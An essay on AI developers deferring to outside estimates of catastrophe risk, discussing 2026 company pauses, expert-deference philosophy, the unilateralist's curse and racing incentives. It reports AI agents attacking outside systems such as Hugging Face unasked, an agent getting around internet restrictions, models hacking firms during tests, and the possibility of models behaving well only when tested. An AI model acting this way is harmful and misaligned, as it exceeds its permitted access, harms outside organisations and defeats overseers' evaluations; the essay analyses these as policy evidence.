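In July, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research, but gave no probability of catastrophe.

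On 12 September, Amodei went further and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

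Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward, according to Business Standard. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later qualified this, saying research itself was unlikely to slow. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thought each company should set its own pace, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected a pause.

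### What the companies did

The table lists the main decisions and the reasons the companies gave for them.

| Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| August: OpenAI temporarily slows scaling | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence of dangerous hacking ability in its Astra model |
| September: OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work after agents acted without authorisation |
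| 28 September: OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model |
| Announced 30 November: Anthropic postpones the general release of some advanced models | The models had not met its standards |
| Announced 30 November: Anthropic delays training its next model from November to at least January | Precaution |

None of the stated reasons is an estimated probability of catastrophe. In the first four rows, the company was responding to an incident or to what it had found in a model. The Associated Press attributed the September pause to agents that had probed government websites, while the Press Trust of India attributed it to an agent that got around its internet restrictions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety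 work* distinguishes Anthropic's postponed releases from its training delay.

The training delay is different. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident or credible concern about one prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to improve alignment and to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. But Amodei had written in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, so the attack may have influenced this decision too.

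The probability estimates could still have mattered indirectly. Hubinger's figure attracted attention just before Amodei's essay, and public fear may make it easier for a chief executive to announce a delay. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much difference this made.

### What makes a developer different

The expert principle covers what a decision maker should believe after learning only the expert's number. A developer has more evidence than that, because it has tested unreleased models, knows which safeguards it plans to add, and employs some of the people an outside panel would consult. Few members of the MIT Delphi panel worked at frontier AI companies, so the panel's averages probably reflect little of this private evidence.

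However, a developer may not have examined the evidence it holds. Cyprus Mail reports that the companies' models hacked into other firms' systems during tests, and that in most cases the companies found out months later. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs before announcing that Claude had broken into three organisations. A developer that rejects an outside estimate because it knows its own systems better should have to show that it has examined its evidence.

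The developer also profits from proceeding, while other people bear most of the loss if it is wrong. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $10 billion on a precaution that removes a fifth of the risk of the example panel's catastrophe. That event would kill at least 800 million people, a loss of $8,000 trillion at $10 million a death. For society, the precaution breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 160,000. Shareholders can't lose more than the company's value, so if they consider only their shares, the precaution breaks even at a risk of 5%.

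A company could therefore defer completely to the panel's median of 5% and still have no clear financial reason to take the precaution. To justify its decision to everyone else, it has to count their losses too. Zuckerberg argues that legal liability already gives AI companies a strong incentive to prevent harm. This is plausible for a loss of a few billion dollars, but a company worth $1 trillion could not pay damages of $8,000 trillion.

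### Who gives the estimates

Insiders' estimates are not a random sample of informed opinion. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, so its staff may be more worried than most AI researchers. The most worried employees are also the most likely to resign with a public warning. Nanda's video came from a project by Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, which would attract people with something to warn about.

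Other pressures lower the estimates. People who consider the risk intolerable may never join an AI company, and those who stay may have shares, colleagues and a career to protect. Participants in the Palisade project said that AI companies celebrated employees who built new models more than those who urged caution.

Companies have mixed incentives too. The L.A. Times mentions the suspicion that the biggest companies talk about danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. But Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, notes that AI stocks fell after the September calls for restraint and that the market gives companies a strong reason not to slow down. However, Anthropic's shares closed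 15.9% higher on the day it announced its delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Reuters reported before Anthropic's share sale that the company planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to mention even unlikely dangers to investors, so an outsider can infer little from the warning about how likely executives think such a catastrophe is. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity, because he gave up his job. But a sincere person can still be badly calibrated, and nobody knows how far the various pressures on insiders move their estimates overall, so one can't correct for them by simply adding or subtracting a few points.

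### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Suppose an outside panel estimates a 5% chance that a release will cause a catastrophe, and the developer estimates 0.5%. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in the developer's position should replace their own reasons with an authority's judgment or weigh that judgment alongside those reasons.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's directive should replace some of a person's own reasons for acting. He considered the authority justified if following it would lead the person to do what she has reason to do more reliably than deciding for herself. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extended this argument to belief. She argued that if a person conscientiously judges that an authority is more likely than she is to reach the truth, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons for and against the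 claim.

A calculation shows the appeal of this view. Suppose that out of 100 releases, the panel correctly judges the safety of 90 and the developer 80, and that their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree about 26 releases, and the panel will be right about 18 of those. A developer that always follows the panel will get 90 decisions right, while one that overrules it in a random half of the disagreements will average 85.

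Jennifer Lackey objects that people who replace their own reasons with an authority's judgment have no basis left for noticing when the authority is badly wrong, so they could come to accept something outrageous. Lackey and other critics think people should treat an expert more like an adviser and weigh the expert's testimony with the rest of their evidence.

Adding the panel's estimate to the developer's own evidence works better here than replacing that evidence with it. The panel hasn't seen the developer's private tests, so ignoring them would make the developer's estimate worse. Raz's argument arguably doesn't require ignoring them anyway, because an authority's directive replaces only the reasons the authority was supposed to have weighed.

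But the developer also has to decide which private evidence justifies overruling the panel, and it has a financial stake in the answer. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties hands the case to a colleague, even if she is sure she could be fair. Similarly, a developer could privately estimate the risk at 0.5% while committing to act as if it were 5% until someone with no financial stake has confirmed its evidence. This keeps Lackey's safeguard against a mistaken panel and takes from Raz the idea that a person can do better by not always relying on her own judgment.

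### One optimistic developer is enough

Even developers with good intentions and no commercial motive can take too much risk as a group. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action that affects everybody, whether it happens depends on the judgment of the most optimistic person.

Suppose five developers could each release a harmful model, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

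$$1-(1-0.2)^5 \approx 67\%.$$

To bring this down to 20%, each developer would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 4.4%.

Pooling can help a great deal. The next table shows the probability that a harmful release goes ahead under different rules, assuming that the developers' errors are normally distributed on a log-odds scale. In the last column, every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5.

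| Rule for release | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer judges it safe | 67% | 49% |
| The median estimate is low enough | 5.8% | 15% |
| The logarithmic pool is low enough | 3.0% | 14% |
| All five judge it safe | 0.03% | 2.4% |

Requiring all five developers to agree gives the lowest figures, but it also blocks more safe releases. If each developer also has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging a safe release harmful, at least one of them will block a safe release 67% of the time, and people will go without the model's benefits.

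Developers could learn from their rivals' judgments without a formal rule. Suppose half of the possible releases are harmful, and each developer judges correctly 80% of the time. A developer that judges a release safe should still assign a 20% probability to its being harmful. If it then learns that four rivals independently judged the release harmful, it should raise that probability to 98%. Developers miss this warning if they keep their assessments secret from each other.

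The curse describes some releases better than others. Once a company offers a model's weights for download, it can't recall the copies people have made, so one developer's mistake may be enough to cause harm. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, although the model may do harm before then.

### Agreeing on the risk and racing anyway

Pooling estimates corrects mistaken judgments, but it doesn't help if the developers already agree on the risk and proceed because they fear losing to each other. Martin compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

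Suppose two developers agree that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if both race, 8% if one does and 4% if neither does. Each company would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If both make the same choice, each earns 6. If only one races, it earns 12 and the other earns nothing. The table gives one company's expected result.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0 − 8 = −8 |
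| Company races | 12 − 8 = 4 | 6 − 10 = −4 |

Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with −4 each, when they could have had 2 each. Pooling their estimates would change nothing, because the estimates are already identical.

Anthropic's record suggests that this is a real obstacle. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards it must add as its models become more capable. In February 2026, the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. A company with this policy could accept an outside panel's 40% estimate and still not pause, because its decision would also depend on its lead over competitors. Some supporters of these voluntary commitments say they never relied on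 companies to pause alone and mainly hoped the commitments would become a basis for regulation.

In June, Anthropic conceded that it would be easier for one company to pause alone, but argued that this would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks AI companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination. In his view, a company doing something very dangerous should just slow down.

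In the example, this dispute depends on whether slowing down alone would lower or raise the risk. If the rival races, a company that slows down gives up 6 and lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. That is worthwhile if the company values the loss from a catastrophe at more than 300. The public's loss would be far larger than the company's own, so a company that took it seriously would slow down alone. But if the company that slows down is the more careful of the two, its absence might raise the risk from 10% to 11%. Slowing down alone would then be wrong however large the loss. Neither Anthropic's argument nor Irving's shows which way the risk would move.

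Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down a little without an agreement. Amodei calls the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is only a modest test of his willingness to fall behind. According to ABC News, the testing group METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

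A shared rule would address the race more directly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, proposes common safety standards. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. If every company had to stop at the same threshold, none would fall behind the others by stopping. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and would need government support.

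### The case for not deferring

A developer has some good reasons not to adopt an outside estimate. The estimate leaves out private evidence, and it usually covers the total risk from AI rather than the risk the developer's next model would add. Even if AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, the next model could add almost no risk if rivals would release an equally dangerous one anyway, or reduce the risk if it helped people defend against more dangerous models.

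In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. A panel that doesn't know a company's plans has to guess how careful the company will be, and a careful company may reasonably expect to do better than the panel assumed.

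Despite Amodei's optimism, this argument has a weakness. Every developer can make it, including careless ones, and each controls only part of the total risk. A probability can also be useful even if people's choices can change it. For example, a doctor can tell a smoker her probability of getting lung cancer without implying that she can't quit.

Executives would remain responsible for a decision based on deference, but that is no reason to ignore the outside estimate.

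Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. The promise depends on people at Anthropic changing their minds, and they have strong reasons not to.

### An estimate the developer must answer

Under partial deference, the developer would still make the decision but couldn't ignore outsiders. Before the developer trained or released a more capable model, a third party would commission an outside panel to estimate the probability of a specified catastrophe if the developer proceeded and if it didn't, as in the conditional forecasts of epidemics. The developer would then have to publish its own estimates and explain in writing any difference from the panel's before going ahead.

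Suppose the panel thinks that proceeding would add a 5% risk, and the developer thinks 0.5%. To move from the panel's odds of 1:19 to its own 1:199, the developer needs evidence about ten times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. If safe models pass a certain test 95% of the time and dangerous ones 30% of the time, a safe model is about 3.2 times as likely to pass. Passing two such tests would justify the developer's 0.5% if the tests were independent. If the second only repeated the first, the risk would be about 1.6%. Passing would be even weaker evidence if the model could recognise a test and behave well during it.

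Outsiders would need to check these claims. Independent evaluators could do this from inside the company, and Anthropic has begun to let them in. But thezvi reports that AI companies are not giving such evaluators the full access an employee would have, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the rules without revealing much. Someone other than the developer should therefore decide whether the developer's answer is good enough. Amodei's proposed legislation would let regulators block training or deployment when they considered the risk unacceptable.

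The process would also need time. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a standing panel and the developer had agreed on the questions beforehand, the panel could probably produce an estimate in that time and the developer could respond to it. If the developer failed to justify its lower figure, it would have to act on the panel's figure and count the public's losses as well as its own.

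A written answer would make companies distinguish between two reasons for proceeding, though it wouldn't stop a race. A developer that thinks the panel has overestimated the risk would have to produce its evidence. One that accepts the estimate but fears being overtaken would have to admit it, and a regulator could then impose the same delay on its rivals.
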